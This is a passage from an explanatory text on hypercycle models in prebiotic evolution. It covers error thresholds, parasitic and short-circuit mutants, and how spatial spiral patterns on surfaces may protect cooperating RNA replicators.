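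A ring of four is the largest that settles to steady shares when unaided rates are equal, and its total length again grows with the logarithm of K. Raising K from 100 to 1,000 increases the total from 446 letters to about 850, and raising it to 10,000 gives about 1,300. Each tenfold improvement in the catalysts therefore adds some 400 letters. Halving the error rate per letter has a greater effect, because it doubles the total for any ring.

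Szilágyi and colleagues, who are otherwise severe critics of the hypercycle, accept that a ring can keep information that one long strand would lose, within a range of copying accuracies. The figures above support them. A single strand of 446 letters at an error rate of 1% would produce a correct copy only about once in 86 attempts, so to persist it would have to copy more than 86 times as fast as its mutants. Under Silvestre and Fontanari's cap, a ring can still extend the message, but only up to a limit.

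According to *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025), researchers have explored several proposed solutions to the error threshold in models but have not demonstrated any of them experimentally.

### When one member can already survive alone

Mutual support looks effective in the symmetric ring because the members could not survive without it. A more realistic starting point may be a master sequence that already copies faster than its mutants. Campos and colleagues give this master an unaided rate of a, and the other members and the error tail a rate of 1. The master can then survive alone as long as Q is above 1/a. A ring improves on this only if it can keep all its members at some Q below 1/a.

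Weak coupling does the opposite. The formulas of Campos and colleagues show that, up to a certain coupling strength, the first m members of the ring can coexist only if

Q > 1/a + (m − 1)(a − 1)²/(Ka).

The first term on the right is the master's own threshold, and each further member adds to it. With a = 10, K = 90 and four members, the ring loses its information piece by piece as Q falls. All four members survive if Q is above 0.37, three survive between 0.37 and 0.28, and two between 0.28 and 0.19. The master, which is the most self-sufficient member, then persists alone down to 0.10.

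Copying errors also raise the coupling strength needed for coexistence. For the ring of four in this example, the minimum K rises from 27 with perfect copying to about 61 when half the copies are faulty.

Until K reaches 387, closing the chain into a ring makes no difference to the accuracy that four members need. The general formula for this point is

K_h = (a − 1)[n(a + 1) − 1].

Above K_h, the ring survives at accuracies where the open chain would lose members, because the last member's help to the master now matters. The ring also gains a second, unstable equilibrium and can collapse abruptly, much like the symmetric ring.

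Even then the ring does not immediately do better than the master alone. Its threshold Q_h is the positive solution of

K²Q_h² + 2K(a − 1 + 2n)Q_h + (a − 1)² − 4nK = 0.

The ring draws level with the master when Q_h = 1/a. Putting that value into the equation, multiplying by a² and collecting terms leaves

K² − 2a(a − 1)(2n − 1)K + a²(a − 1)² = 0,

and the larger solution is

K_c = a(a − 1)[2n − 1 + 2√(n(n − 1))].

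For a = 10 and n = 4, this is about 1,250. Substituting K = 1,253.5 and Q_h = 0.1 into the threshold equation confirms the result to within rounding. A ring of two would need about 525, and a master that helps its own kind would need only 90.

The required coupling strength is therefore of order a², so mutual support is less likely to help a master that already copies much faster than its mutants. A master that copies ten times as fast gains protection from a ring of four only if the help, at full strength, is about 125 times the master's unaided copying rate.

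Campos and colleagues call this result "rather frustrating". Modern enzymes do speed up reactions by such factors, but Campos and colleagues find it difficult to argue that equally efficient catalysts existed before life. They also suggest, more optimistically, that modern enzymes are so efficient because their ancestors had to meet this requirement.

Campos and colleagues suggest that a ring could have formed in stages among the members of a quasispecies. Coupling of order a would be enough for a chain, and a ring with real protection against errors could follow once the catalysts had improved. They concede that this last step is a major one. The intermediate stages avoid the critical mass problem of the symmetric ring, because the master can maintain itself while the others join it.

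Unequal rates can help a ring survive at slightly lower accuracy, although Silvestre and Fontanari cite them as one reason to treat their formula for the number of members as an upper limit. When K is about 1,250, a ring of four with a tenfold master survives down to an accuracy of 0.100, compared with 0.107 for a symmetric ring.

### Why errors count twice

The thresholds for helped copying contain a square root. When coupling is very strong, both the symmetric ring and the ring with a fast master survive down to approximately

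Q = 2√(n/K).

A single replicator with a fixed advantage of K over its mutants would survive at an accuracy as low as about 1/K. With K = 10,000, that is 0.0001, while a ring of four needs about 0.04.

The square root appears because inaccurate copying reduces both the fraction of a ring member's copies that are correct and the number of correct helpers available to make those copies. An ordinary replicator suffers only the first effect, because its mutants may crowd it but do not slow its copying.

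*Escalation of error catastrophe for enzymatic self-replicators* (Obermayer and Frey, 2009) reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model. Each strand has one part that determines its catalytic shape and a short recognition region, and it helps only strands whose recognition region matches its own. An error in the first part puts a copy in the error tail. If the error is in the recognition region, the copy still folds correctly and replicates at a moderate rate without help, but it no longer finds a partner.

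Obermayer and Frey simulated a population of 10,000 strands, each 32 letters long, and found two thresholds as the error rate rose. Helped copying broke down first, and abruptly. The correctly folded strands survived without it up to a higher error rate, then gradually disappeared too. The unaided rate in this example was 5 and the coupling strength only 10. Obermayer and Frey calculate that helped copying becomes more robust than unaided copying only when the coupling strength is on the order of the unaided rate squared. For a very short recognition region, this condition is the same as the one the formula for K_c gives with n = 1.

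For strong coupling, they estimate that a ring can tolerate an error rate per letter of about

μ = ln(γ/n)/(2L),

where γ is their symbol for the coupling strength and L is the length of each member. A single strand with a fixed advantage of γ could tolerate about ln(γ)/L. The 2 in the denominator is the cost of counting errors twice.

In a ring of two, the dependence on helpers can cancel the whole gain from dividing the message. Each half has L/2 letters, which alone would double the tolerable error rate, but the dependence halves it again. The tolerable error rate is then ln(γ/2)/L, slightly lower than for the undivided strand.

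The estimate leaves out a constant inside the logarithm, so it somewhat overstates how much the ring can hold. Under the exact condition for the symmetric ring, with a coupling strength of 1,000 and an error rate of 1% per letter, a ring of two can hold about 490 letters, a ring of three 680 and a ring of four 850. An undivided strand with a fixed thousandfold advantage could hold 690, so only the ring of four does better, by less than a quarter.

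This comparison favors the unaided strand, because it is unclear how such a strand could copy a thousand times as fast as its mutants. That speed would most likely come from a catalyst, and if the strand has to encode the catalyst itself, it again depends on correct helpers. The ring still holds more information in total than a self-helper with the same coupling strength. But the comparison does show that a high copying rate protects information much better when the rate does not depend on how many other correct strands are present.

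Obermayer and Frey began one run of the same simulations with 1,000 correctly folded strands that had random recognition regions. At first no region was common enough for help to matter. Chance fluctuations then made one region more common, the strands carrying it began to help one another, and they and their close mutants came to dominate the population. Chance can thus bring a small population to the critical mass that helped copying needs to get started.

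They consider it extremely unlikely that a ring would re-form after breaking down. Its former members become ordinary competitors, and one of them drives out the rest. Several different members would then have to appear at once by chance, all sufficiently common and with the right links between them.

### Rings of five or more

Obermayer and Frey found no stable equilibrium for a ring of five and noted that Campos and colleagues had found one. Both results can be correct, because Obermayer and Frey gave all members the same rates, and the narrow stable region that Campos and colleagues found vanishes when the rates are equal. Even within that region, the ring of five is no more resistant to errors than a chain of five.

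Larger rings oscillate, so the condition for an equilibrium may not be the condition for their survival. Silvestre and Fontanari checked this numerically for a ring of twelve with K = 1,000. They found that the oscillations ended at a Q of about 0.196, where the equilibrium also disappears according to the formula. They had no proof that the two thresholds must coincide, but proposed that the formula holds for rings of any size.

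More precise calculations have shown that judging a ring's survival by whether an equilibrium exists is slightly too optimistic. For a symmetric ring of five with weak coupling, Puig and colleagues found that the oscillations disappear when copying accuracy falls to 0.91614, and the equilibria disappear at 0.91607. Between these values an equilibrium still exists, but it is unstable, and the ring dies out. The gap grows with the size of the ring, reaching about 0.002 for eight members. In one of their examples, a ring of five with unequal unaided replication rates, it reached about 0.005.

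Corrections of this size hardly change the amount of information in a ring. Chance fluctuations remain the more serious threat to large rings. Silvestre and Fontanari acknowledge that they took "an optimistic stance" by counting oscillating rings as viable.

### When faulty copies also get help

These ring models also make the favourable assumption that helpers never help copy strands in the error tail. A real catalyst would have to distinguish a correct strand from one with a single wrong letter, which might be far from where the two molecules bind. Obermayer and Frey (2010), in *Error thresholds for self- and cross-specific enzymatic replication*, identify the copying of non-functional strands as one of the main problems for a replicator that is also an enzyme.

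Silvestre and Fontanari found that if the members also help the tail, the largest possible number of members falls, but the ring otherwise behaves much the same. Their calculation treats all faulty copies as one class with the same average properties, so it leaves out the possibility that a particular mutant receives more help than the member it came from. Such a mutant can spread by selection even if copying errors have become rare.

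## How do parasites and short circuits break a coalition?

A mutant that gets help from a ring grows along with it and can do far more damage than the error tail, which only crowds the ring. One such mutant, the parasite, gives no help in return. Another, the short circuit, helps a member further round the ring than the original did, cutting out the members in between.

A ring that is stable with a fixed set of members can still fail when new mutants appear. Szilágyi and colleagues call a set of replicators evolutionarily stable only if no mutant can corrupt it or reduce the number of types that coexist. The equations for coexistence don't test this. Hogeweg (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*, describes the basic hypercycle as an ecological system without ongoing mutation and says its well-mixed version ends in a "parasite catastrophe".

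### Why selection does not favor giving help

In 1979 the British biologist John Maynard Smith objected that helping in a hypercycle is altruistic, meaning it benefits others but not the strand that helps. In *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites*, Frank credits him with observing that a member could therefore become a parasite, taking help from its predecessor and giving none to its successor.

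A member's copying rate depends on the help it receives, not the help it gives, so a mutation that improves or destroys member 2's help to member 3 does not change how fast the mutant itself copies. Lecture slides from Utrecht University likewise describe selection for receiving catalysis but none for giving it.

When member 2 helps member 3, the help returns around the cycle, because member 3 helps member 1, which helps member 2. The returning help reaches every strand that member 1 recognizes as member 2, including strands that have stopped helping member 3. A helpful strand and an idle one next to it get the same return, so neither gains on the other.

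Eigen and Schuster (1982) conceded half of this in *Stages of Emerging Life*. They considered a mutation that does not change how an RNA is copied but makes the protein it encodes a better catalyst. In a well-mixed solution, they wrote, the better protein does not specifically favor the mutant RNA. By the same reasoning, a worse protein does not specifically harm the RNA that encodes it.

Helping may also reduce how often a strand is copied. An RNA strand has to fold up to work as a catalyst and unfold to serve as a template. A strand that spends less time folded helps less but can be copied more of the time, so selection may favor strands that help less.

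### When a parasite can invade

Carsten Bresch, Ursula Niesert and Dieter Harnasch took up the problem of parasites in 1980 and 1981. The condition for a parasite to spread follows from comparing it with the member it competes with most directly. Suppose that member 1 helps its rightful successor, member 2, with coupling strength K_2 and a parasite with coupling strength K_p. If both have the same unaided rate A and copying is perfect, their shares follow

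dx_2/dt = x_2(A + K_2·x_1 − Φ)

dx_p/dt = x_p(A + K_p·x_1 − Φ).

Dividing each equation by the share gives a growth rate per strand. When the first rate is subtracted from the second, A and Φ cancel, which leaves the growth rate of the ratio between the two:

d ln(x_p/x_2)/dt = (K_p − K_2)·x_1.

As long as member 1 is present, the parasite gains on the successor exactly when K_p > K_2.

The parasite's share does not appear on the right-hand side, so the parasite needs no critical mass. A rival ring starts with few helpers of its own, but the parasite uses the established ring's helpers, so any advantage over the successor is enough for it to spread.

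Take a ring of three in which all coupling strengths are 1, and add a parasite that gets help from member 1 at a strength of 1.2. If the parasite starts at 1% and the three members share the rest equally, the equations give these shares:

| Time | Parasite | Each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 33% |
| 37 | 10% | 30% |
| 84 | 50% | 17% |
| 237 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,620 | 99% | 0.3% |

As the parasite spreads, member 2 becomes rarer, so member 3 gets less help and copies more slowly. Member 1 then gets less help, and so on round the ring. In these equations, all three members decline together because the parasite takes room from them equally and does not use up member 1's help. A real catalyst can work on only one strand at a time, so a parasite would also divert help from member 2, which would then decline first.

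The takeover slows down because the parasite's advantage depends on member 1, which the parasite is crowding out. In a finite population, chance fluctuations eventually remove one of the scarce members. If member 2 disappears first, member 3 still helps member 1 and member 1 still helps the parasite, but nothing helps member 3. Member 3 then disappears, followed by member 1, and the parasite is left copying at its unaided rate. *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* (Könnyű and Czárán, 2013) similarly describes a parasite as turning the ring into a line, with the parasite as the last beneficiary.

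Copying errors make the end more abrupt. In the symmetric ring with an error tail, a parasite that receives help only slightly better than its rival affects the survival condition just as extra members would. If the parasite is r times as common as each member, the condition becomes

KQ² ≥ 4(n + r)(1 − Q).

With three members, K = 100 and Q = 0.5, each member starts at about 16% of the population. The ring collapses once the parasite is 9.5 times as common as each member, with the parasite at 19% and each member at 2%. The parasite then disappears too, because without help it copies no faster than the tail and loses half its copies to errors.

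### Equal and weaker parasites

If K_p = K_2, the ratio of parasite to successor stays constant. In the ring of three, if the parasite were as common as member 2, each of the four types would make up 25% of the population. The ring still works, but nothing restores the ratio after a disturbance, so chance fluctuations can eventually eliminate member 2.

Mutation also pushes the ratio in one direction, since it is much easier to destroy a catalyst than to create one. Suppose a fraction u of member 2's copies lose the ability to help but still receive help with strength K_p. If nearly all copying depends on help, member 2 persists only if

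(1 − u)·K_2 > K_p.

This is the error threshold with the parasite in place of the error tail. With u = 1% and a parasite that receives help 90% as well as member 2, there is about one parasite for every nine helpers. At 98%, parasites and helpers are equally common. At 99% or more, the helpers disappear, so a parasite can replace them without receiving more help than the member it came from.

Parasites that receive much less help die out unless mutation keeps producing them or they have some other advantage. One possible advantage is length. A parasite has to keep the part that its helper recognizes but can lose the part that made it a catalyst, and Szilágyi and colleagues note that shorter mutants usually copy faster, as Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments with viral RNA showed. Allowing for differences in accuracy and unaided rate, the invasion condition becomes

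Q_p(A_p + K_p·x_1) > Q_2(A_2 + K_2·x_1).

At an error rate of 1% per letter, a 100-letter strand has a Q of 0.37 and a 50-letter strand has a Q of 0.61. If help accounts for nearly all copying, the shorter strand can therefore invade even if its coupling strength is only 61% of the successor's.

### Does the ring outgrow its parasites?

According to Szostak and colleagues, Eigen and Schuster argued that parasitic mutants pose no threat to the ring because its members grow faster than exponentially and outgrow the parasitic branches.

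Whether this works depends on the same two coupling strengths. Suppose that food is plentiful, all members are equally common and unaided copying is negligible. Each member then grows at a rate per strand of K·x, where x is the amount of each member, and the parasite grows at K_p·x. The parasite's amount is therefore proportional to x^(K_p/K). When the ring increases a hundredfold, the parasite increases only tenfold if K_p is half of K, so it falls behind, but it increases about 250-fold if K_p = 1.2K.

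The reply is therefore correct for weakly coupled parasites and for strands that get no help. It is wrong for a parasite that benefits more from the help than the successor does, because that parasite also grows faster than exponentially.

Eigen and Schuster's own account of how a ring gains members shows the same gap. In Szostak and colleagues' version, a mutant can join if an existing member helps it more than that member helps its present successor, and if the mutant is in turn a better helper of that successor. The first requirement is also the condition for a parasite to invade, so a mutant that meets only that one spreads without helping the ring in return.

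The second requirement is less strict in the equations. Suppose a ring of two members has coupling strengths of 1, and a mutant appears that receives help from member 2 at a strength of 1.2. If the mutant gives member 1 no help, it takes over. If it helps member 1 at a strength of only 0.1, the three types settle at 48% for the mutant, 29% for member 1 and 24% for member 2. The more common the mutant becomes, the more it helps the member it was displacing, so even a little help can turn a fatal parasite into a member that takes more than it gives. But selection does not preserve that help. A further mutant that gives no help and receives slightly more would replace the first mutant and then the two original members.

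### How a ring gets shorter

A short circuit shrinks the ring but leaves it working. In a ring of five members, each helping the next, suppose a mutant of member 2 helps member 4 instead of member 3. The mutant and the original both get their help from member 1, so the invasion condition determines which survives, regardless of which member each one helps. If the mutant receives slightly more help, it replaces the original. Member 3 then has no helper and disappears, and members 1, 2, 4 and 5 form a ring of four.

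If the mutant and the original receive help equally well, chance can produce the same result. When all coupling strengths are equal, the mutant only has to become as common as the original. From then on, member 4 gets more help than member 3, and member 3 dies out. The original version of member 2 then has no member left to help and becomes a parasite itself.

Member 2 may also gain the ability to help member 4 without losing its ability to help member 3. Member 4 then has two helpers, while member 3 still has only one. If member 2 helps both equally strongly, member 4 always outgrows member 3, and member 3 disappears. If member 2 helps member 4 only half as strongly as it helps member 3, member 3 makes up 11% of the ring at equilibrium and the other four members make up 22% each.

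Further mutations of member 2 can cut out member 4, then member 5, and finally member 1, when member 2 comes to help its own kind. If each strand has 100 letters and all coupling strengths are K, the sequence is:

| Members left | Average copying rate due to help | Letters held |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20K | 500 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.25K | 400 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.33K | 300 |
| 1, 2 | 0.50K | 200 |
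| 2 | K | 100 |

Each time the ring loses a member, the average copying rate rises, because each remaining helper makes up a larger share of the population. The shorter ring therefore grows faster than the longer one but holds less information. Könnyű and Czárán point out that repeated short circuits leave a single replicator, which is also the outcome of competition without a ring.

Short circuits are in one respect harder to prevent than parasites. A parasite ruins the ring it lives on, so selection between whole rings could in principle remove it, but that selection would favor a short circuit if rings compete only on growth rate.

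### Can a ring evolve resistance?

Bratus and colleagues (2026) report rings that first collapsed under parasites and later repelled them. They let every coupling strength in the ring change, including those that started at zero, so that any member could come to help any other or itself. They capped the sum of the squared coupling strengths. The population reached its long-run state before the strengths shifted noticeably. At each small step, they chose the changes that most increased the average copying rate at equilibrium without driving any member extinct.

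The first test was a ring of five with coupling strengths of 1 and a parasite that got help from member 5 at a strength of 1.7. Before adaptation, the ring collapsed and only the parasite survived. After 200 steps of adaptation, the ring survived and the parasite died out. Against a parasite with a strength of 1.8, 200 steps were too few but 250 were enough. The next test was a ring of nine with two parasites, each of which got help from two members at a strength of 0.95. This ring also collapsed at first but repelled both parasites after 200 steps. Each parasite link was weaker than the ring's own, but two together gave a parasite nearly twice the help a member received, so a parasite with several weak links can invade where one with a single weak link would fail.

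In a rough reconstruction of the five-member case, the coalition becomes resistant because its members gain links to one another while the parasite still gets help only from member 5. The reconstruction assumes that each step adds 0.001 to each of the 20 missing links, while the five original links weaken just enough to keep the sum of squares at its starting value of 5. After 200 steps the new links have a strength of 0.2 and the old ones about 0.92. If all members are equally common, each one's copying rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.343. A parasite with a link strength of 1.7 is copied at a rate of 1.7/5 = 0.34, so it narrowly loses. A parasite with a strength of 1.8 would have a rate of 0.36 and win at this point, but it would lose after 250 steps, when the members' rate is 0.373.

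So the evolved ring resists the parasite because its members have acquired many new sources of help, while the parasite's coupling strengths stay fixed. A parasite that arose by mutation inside the ring would not be limited in this way, because a mutant of member 1 that stopped helping would inherit member 1's ability to receive help from all five members. If it received that help 1% better than member 1, it would replace member 1, as it would in the simple ring.

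An even larger problem is how the model chooses changes. It selects those that raise the ring's average copying rate, but Maynard Smith objected that selection among strands does not favor what is good for the ring. As the earlier ring of three showed, a variant that receives more help and gives less can spread while lowering that average. Bratus and colleagues show that selection reliably raises the average only when each member helps another as strongly as the other helps it. A ring of three or more does not meet this condition, and they postulate that average fitness rises during evolution.

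Even under this criterion, the ring keeps all its members only because the calculation rules out extinction. When Bratus and colleagues removed that condition, members disappeared one by one until a single replicator remained. The reason resembles the one for short circuits. When the sum of squares is 5, five members that help one another and themselves equally can reach an average rate of 0.45, while a single replicator that puts all its help into its own kind can reach 2.2.

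In the model, a densely connected coalition can resist some parasites that would destroy a simple ring. This does not resolve Maynard Smith's objection, because the model does not explain how selection on individual strands would produce or maintain those connections. Strands that give help would have to benefit from that help more than strands that do not. Frank concludes that parasitism appears inevitable in hypercycles unless their members are bound together in space, so that strands interact mainly with close relatives.

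## Can spatial structure rescue the coalition?

In a well-stirred pool, any strand can meet any other, so a parasite draws on every copy of its helper. On a surface, such as the face of a mineral, molecules that hardly move meet only their neighbours. A parasite that multiplies there crowds out the helpers around it and loses the help it needs, while helpers a short distance away keep copying. The coalition can survive if the parasite runs out of nearby helpers before it reaches fresh ones.

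Location also changes who benefits when a strand helps others. In a stirred pool, helpful and idle strands share equally in the help that comes back, but on a surface, copies settle next to the strands they came from, so more of that help goes to the helper's own relatives.

### A hypercycle on a grid

Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg of Utrecht University modelled the hypercycle on a surface in *Spiral wave structure in pre-biotic evolution* (1991). Their model is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a computer updates step by step, using rules that involve only a cell and its neighbours. Each cell is empty or holds one molecule.

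Rosas and Fontanari (2003), in *Spatial Dynamics and the Evolution of Enzyme Production*, restate the rules for a simpler system. At each step a molecule decays with a fixed probability and leaves its cell empty. A molecule can copy itself only into an empty cell directly above, below or beside it. A helper assists the copying if it is among both the eight cells surrounding the molecule and the eight surrounding the empty cell. Each possible outcome for the empty cell has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

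Suppose the weights are 10 for staying empty, 1 for unaided copying and 50 for each helper within reach. A lone molecule of member 2 next to an empty cell has a 1/11, or 9%, chance of filling it. With one copy of member 1 within reach, the chance rises to 51/61, or 84%. If a parasite next to the same cell can use the same helper, and gets a weight of 60 from it instead of 50, the parasite fills the cell 50% of the time and member 2 fills it 42% of the time. The parasite therefore still has the advantage locally, as it does in a pool.

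Boerlijst and Hogeweg also let the molecules diffuse, or wander at random. Scheuring, Czárán and colleagues (2003) write in *Spatial Models of Prebiotic Evolution* that even fairly strong diffusion does not break up the pattern that forms.

### How the spirals form

Suppose a run starts with the members in random positions. Member 2 copies fastest where member 1 is common, so a patch of member 2 grows into a neighbouring patch of member 1 as the molecules there decay. Member 3 grows into member 2 in the same way, and so on round the ring. Because each patch grows into the member that helps it while the next member grows into it from behind, the patches become moving bands. Where all the members meet around one point, the bands form a spiral that rotates about it.

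The bands travel outward from the centre, so a cell some way out holds each member in turn. From the centre outward, the members appear in reverse order, with member 3 inside member 2 and member 2 inside member 1, so each band has its helper on its outer side. Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995), in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*, describe such a wave as rising steeply when help arrives, then declining slowly as the molecules decay.

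Ring size matters on a surface, as it did in the pool. Hogeweg (2025), in *Prebiotic evolution*, shows irregular waves for a ring of four and stable spirals for a ring of nine. Boerlijst and Hogeweg report that spirals need at least five members when help is the dominant interaction. A well-mixed ring also begins to oscillate at five members, and the spirals are those same oscillations spread over a surface. In a pool, a member becomes scarce everywhere at once, and chance can then eliminate it. On a surface, different places are at different points in the cycle, so every member is always common somewhere, which removes the main obstacle to rings of more than four members.

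### What happens to a parasite

If a parasite that gets help from member 1 appears partway out in a spiral, it competes with member 2, which uses the same helper, and may do so very successfully. But the band of member 1 is moving outward, and the parasite has to move with it to keep getting help. Parasites that fall behind have no helper nearby. They decay, and members 3, 4 and so on, which do have helpers, fill the empty cells before the next band of member 1 arrives.

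The parasite therefore travels towards the edge of the spiral, where the outgoing bands run into those of a neighbouring spiral. The band of member 1 ends there, and Szilágyi and colleagues report that the parasite decays. All the molecules in the spiral eventually descend from those at the centre, so a molecule near the edge has no lasting descendants, however fast it copies.

A parasite introduced exactly at the centre, however, can kill the spiral. All the members meet there, so the parasite's helper is always close by, and no bands arrive from further in to push the parasite away. If the spiral dies, neighbouring spirals spread into the space and either destroy the parasite or enclose it in a small "cyst" where it lingers.

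In a ring with more members, more bands separate the regions where any given member is abundant. In Complexity Explorables' interactive version of the model, parasites usually fail to take over a ring of six or nine members, because they seldom encounter a region rich in the one member they need. Small rings without spirals resist parasites less reliably. Sardanyés and Solé put a ring of two on a grid with parasites and found that the ring could eliminate the parasites, coexist with them or die out with them.

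### Selection between spirals

Spirals that turn at different speeds compete. Where two of them meet, their bands collide, and each collision removes one band from each side. The faster spiral sends out bands more often, so the line of collision moves towards the slower one. Suppose one spiral turns once in 50 steps and the other once in 60, and their bands travel at the same speed v. If the line moves at speed u, bands reach it from the two sides at rates proportional to (v − u)/50 and (v + u)/60. These rates must be equal because the bands disappear in pairs, so u = v/11. The faster spiral takes over its neighbour's territory at this speed until it reaches the neighbour's centre.

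This competition can favour traits that are bad for the individual molecule, the most surprising being early decay. In a pool, a strand that breaks down sooner leaves fewer copies and loses to its rivals. In a spiral, faster decay empties cells sooner, which lets the next member move in earlier and makes the whole spiral turn faster. Hogeweg reports selection for higher decay rates on the grid. This selection drives the spirals towards the point beyond which the pattern becomes disordered.

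Selection can also favour giving help, which it cannot do in a pool. A mutant of member 2 that gives member 3 more help gains nothing directly. But if it arises at the centre and speeds up the rotation, its descendants fill the spiral, and the spiral displaces its neighbours. This only partly answers Maynard Smith's objection, because at the centre a strand that gives no help but receives slightly more can still replace one that helps. Selection between spirals can act against this only after the spiral has slowed down or died.

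### Starting from a few molecules

On a surface, replicators also need to reach a critical mass only locally. In a pool, a replicator that can copy only with the help of its own kind cannot invade a population of replicators that copy unaided. Rosas and Fontanari tested whether it could invade on a grid of 200 by 200 cells with molecules that could not move. A small colony had an appreciable chance of taking over the whole grid.

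A related test started with four self-helpers around one empty cell on an otherwise empty grid. The colony had some chance of lasting indefinitely when each helper's weight was above about 0.019, where a cell staying empty has a weight of 1. At that value, the middle cell has a 13% chance of filling at each step, and each molecule has a 5% chance of decaying. Four molecules next to one another have all the helpers they need, even if the thousands of cells around them are empty.

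The "once-for-ever" advantage of an established coalition weakens for the same reason. Rosas and Fontanari found that a slightly more efficient self-helper could not displace an established one, but a much more efficient one often could. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, however, a new hypercycle that shares no members with the old one cannot invade established spirals. But Hogeweg lists freedom from once-only selection as one advantage of the spatial model. Both can be right if the replacements are variants of the resident members, which can spread from a spiral's centre because their helpers are already there. A new ring has to bring all its members together in one spot.

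### Short circuits on a surface

Spirals give much less protection against short circuits, the mutants that cut members out of the ring. To complete a turn, a spiral needs one takeover of each cell per member. If every takeover lasts 10 steps, a spiral of seven members turns once in 70 steps and a spiral of six once in 60, so the smaller one advances on the larger at one thirteenth of the speed of the bands. The competition that selects for good helpers therefore also selects for the loss of members.

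This shrinkage may have a lower limit. In the contests that Hogeweg lists, a ring of six beats the ring of seven from which it arose, but a ring of five withstands a mutant that would shorten it to four. Hogeweg gives no winner between six and five. The ring of five probably resists because a ring of four does not form stable spirals. If so, a long ring on a surface would shrink to five or six members instead of collapsing to a single replicator, though everything encoded in the other members would still be lost.

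Szilágyi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They say short circuits can spread in a spatial hypercycle and leave it open to parasites, even though rings too short to form spirals are at a disadvantage.

Helping may also reduce a molecule's own replication, since it cannot copy itself while it is copying another. Most of these models ignore this loss. Boerlijst and Hogeweg included it as a rate s at which each member removes molecules of its helper. Help outweighs the loss if K·d > s·A, where K is the coupling strength, d the decay rate and A the unaided copying rate. With their values of K = 0.5, d = 0.05 and A = 0.1, this holds when s is below 0.25.

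Above that point, rings with an odd number of members still form spirals. Rings with an even number separate into patches that each contain every second member, and one kind of patch slowly takes over, so a ring of four ends up with only two members. The patches also outcompete the spirals of odd rings, and a short circuit that arises near the centre of an odd ring's spiral can easily trigger such patches.

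### Why continuous models disagree with the grid

Instead of tracking single molecules, one can give each member a density x_i that varies smoothly from place to place. Without the cost of helping, the continuous model of Boerlijst and Hogeweg is

∂x_i/∂t = (1 − Σx_k)·x_i·(A + K·x_(i−1)) − d·x_i + D·∇²x_i.

The first term describes copying into free space, the second describes decay, and the third describes diffusion, which moves molecules from denser to emptier places at a speed set by D. Rings of nine form spirals in this model too.

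In 1994 Mikael Cronhjort and Clas Blomberg tested a continuous model of the hypercycle against parasites. They found that spirals gave it no protection, though separate clusters of molecules sometimes did. Szilágyi and colleagues also report that continuous versions form fewer spirals and that parasites kill them. But Scheuring and colleagues cite work by Cronhjort and Blomberg as agreeing with the grid model in everything except the numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the 1994 result.

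The disagreement probably arises because a density can become very small without reaching zero. At the diffusion rate Boerlijst and Hogeweg used (D = 0.16), a parasite that spreads from one point for 50 steps is about four millionths as dense 20 cells away as at the starting point. On a grid, four millionths of a molecule almost always means no molecule, and a band without parasites stays free of them. In the equations, that trace remains when the next band of member 1 arrives. In half-empty space, with the helper at a density of 0.5 and the other rates as above, the parasite grows at a net rate of 0.125 per step, so it makes up the whole loss in 100 steps.

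Real molecules are discrete, which favours the grid model. But the grid allows only one molecule per cell, so a band a few cells wide is only a few molecules wide. If a real band were thousands of molecules across, a few parasites would probably get through, and the continuous model might be more accurate. The protection is therefore most believable for small numbers of molecules on a surface. *3D hypercycles have no stable spatial structure* (Nyberg and Cronhjort, 1996) casts doubt on whether the pattern itself is stable in three dimensions.

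A gradual change in conditions across space can restore some of the protection. Hogeweg and Boerlijst (1995), in *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles*, varied the decay rate smoothly across a continuous model. The spirals drifted towards the region where they turned fastest. When the decay rate varied outward from a central point, one spiral became anchored in the fastest region. If the gradient was steep enough, the spiral's outer parts broke up and formed new centres, and breakup and renewal reached a lasting balance.

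### Uneven surfaces

Mineral surfaces are not uniform, and abrupt variation is harmful. Scheuring and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with a ring of nine on 400 by 400 cells. They scattered 100 square blocks, each 20 cells wide, in which a molecule had a 5% chance of decaying at each step, compared with 20% everywhere else.

The ring kept its members on this surface until the researchers added 1,000 parasites to one quarter of the grid, about one for every 40 cells. The parasites spread, and the ring was gone within a few thousand steps. On a uniform surface with either decay rate, the same ring drove the parasites back until only small cysts remained.

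The spiral arms varied in width, and parasites could cross from one band of member 1 to the next where the bands of members 3 to 9 were narrow. The protection therefore fails if the bands are too narrow in even a few places. The experiment is a strong objection to the idea that spirals offered protection from parasites on the early Earth, where a perfectly even surface would have been unusual.

### Helping everyone nearby

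In 2000, the Hungarian biologists Tamás Czárán and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a different kind of coalition on a surface. Each member catalyses a step in a shared metabolism, rather than helping a particular partner to copy. This metabolism is a set of chemical reactions that makes the letters from which all the members are built, and production stops if any member is missing.

This fails in a well-mixed pool. All members share the same supply of letters, so the supply does not change which member copies fastest. The fastest member excludes the rest, the metabolism stops, and then the fastest member dies out too.

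On the grid, a molecule can use only letters made nearby. Scheuring and colleagues give the weight with which molecule s competes for an empty cell as

C_s = k_s·(f_1·f_2·…·f_n)^(1/n),

where k_s is its own copying constant and f_i is the number of molecules of type i in its neighbourhood. If any f_i is zero, the molecule cannot copy.

The formula protects rare members because a rare molecule usually has the common types nearby, while a common molecule often has no rare one nearby. Suppose there are three types and type 1 is rare. The neighbourhood of a type 1 molecule might contain one molecule of type 1 and four of each of the others, which gives a product of 16 and a cube root of about 2.5. The neighbourhood of a type 3 molecule further away might contain none of type 1, four of type 2 and five of type 3, so that molecule's weight is zero, however large its copying constant.

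Parasites in this system use the letters and contribute nothing. In one simulation, the three cooperating members had copying constants of 2, 4 and 6 and the parasite had a constant of 8. The members survived, and the parasite persisted at a much lower density than its constant would suggest. Parasites need every member nearby, so wherever they take over, the supply of letters stops and they die out. Molecules from intact neighbourhoods then move back in.

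On a crowded surface, faster diffusion made coexistence easier, because it separated copies of the rare type that would otherwise have competed for the same empty cells. On a sparse surface, it scattered the members too far apart. The coalition collapses in the pool because every molecule shares one supply, not because the molecules move around. Widening the neighbourhoods on the grid has a similar effect, but neighbourhoods that are too small cannot contain a full set of members.

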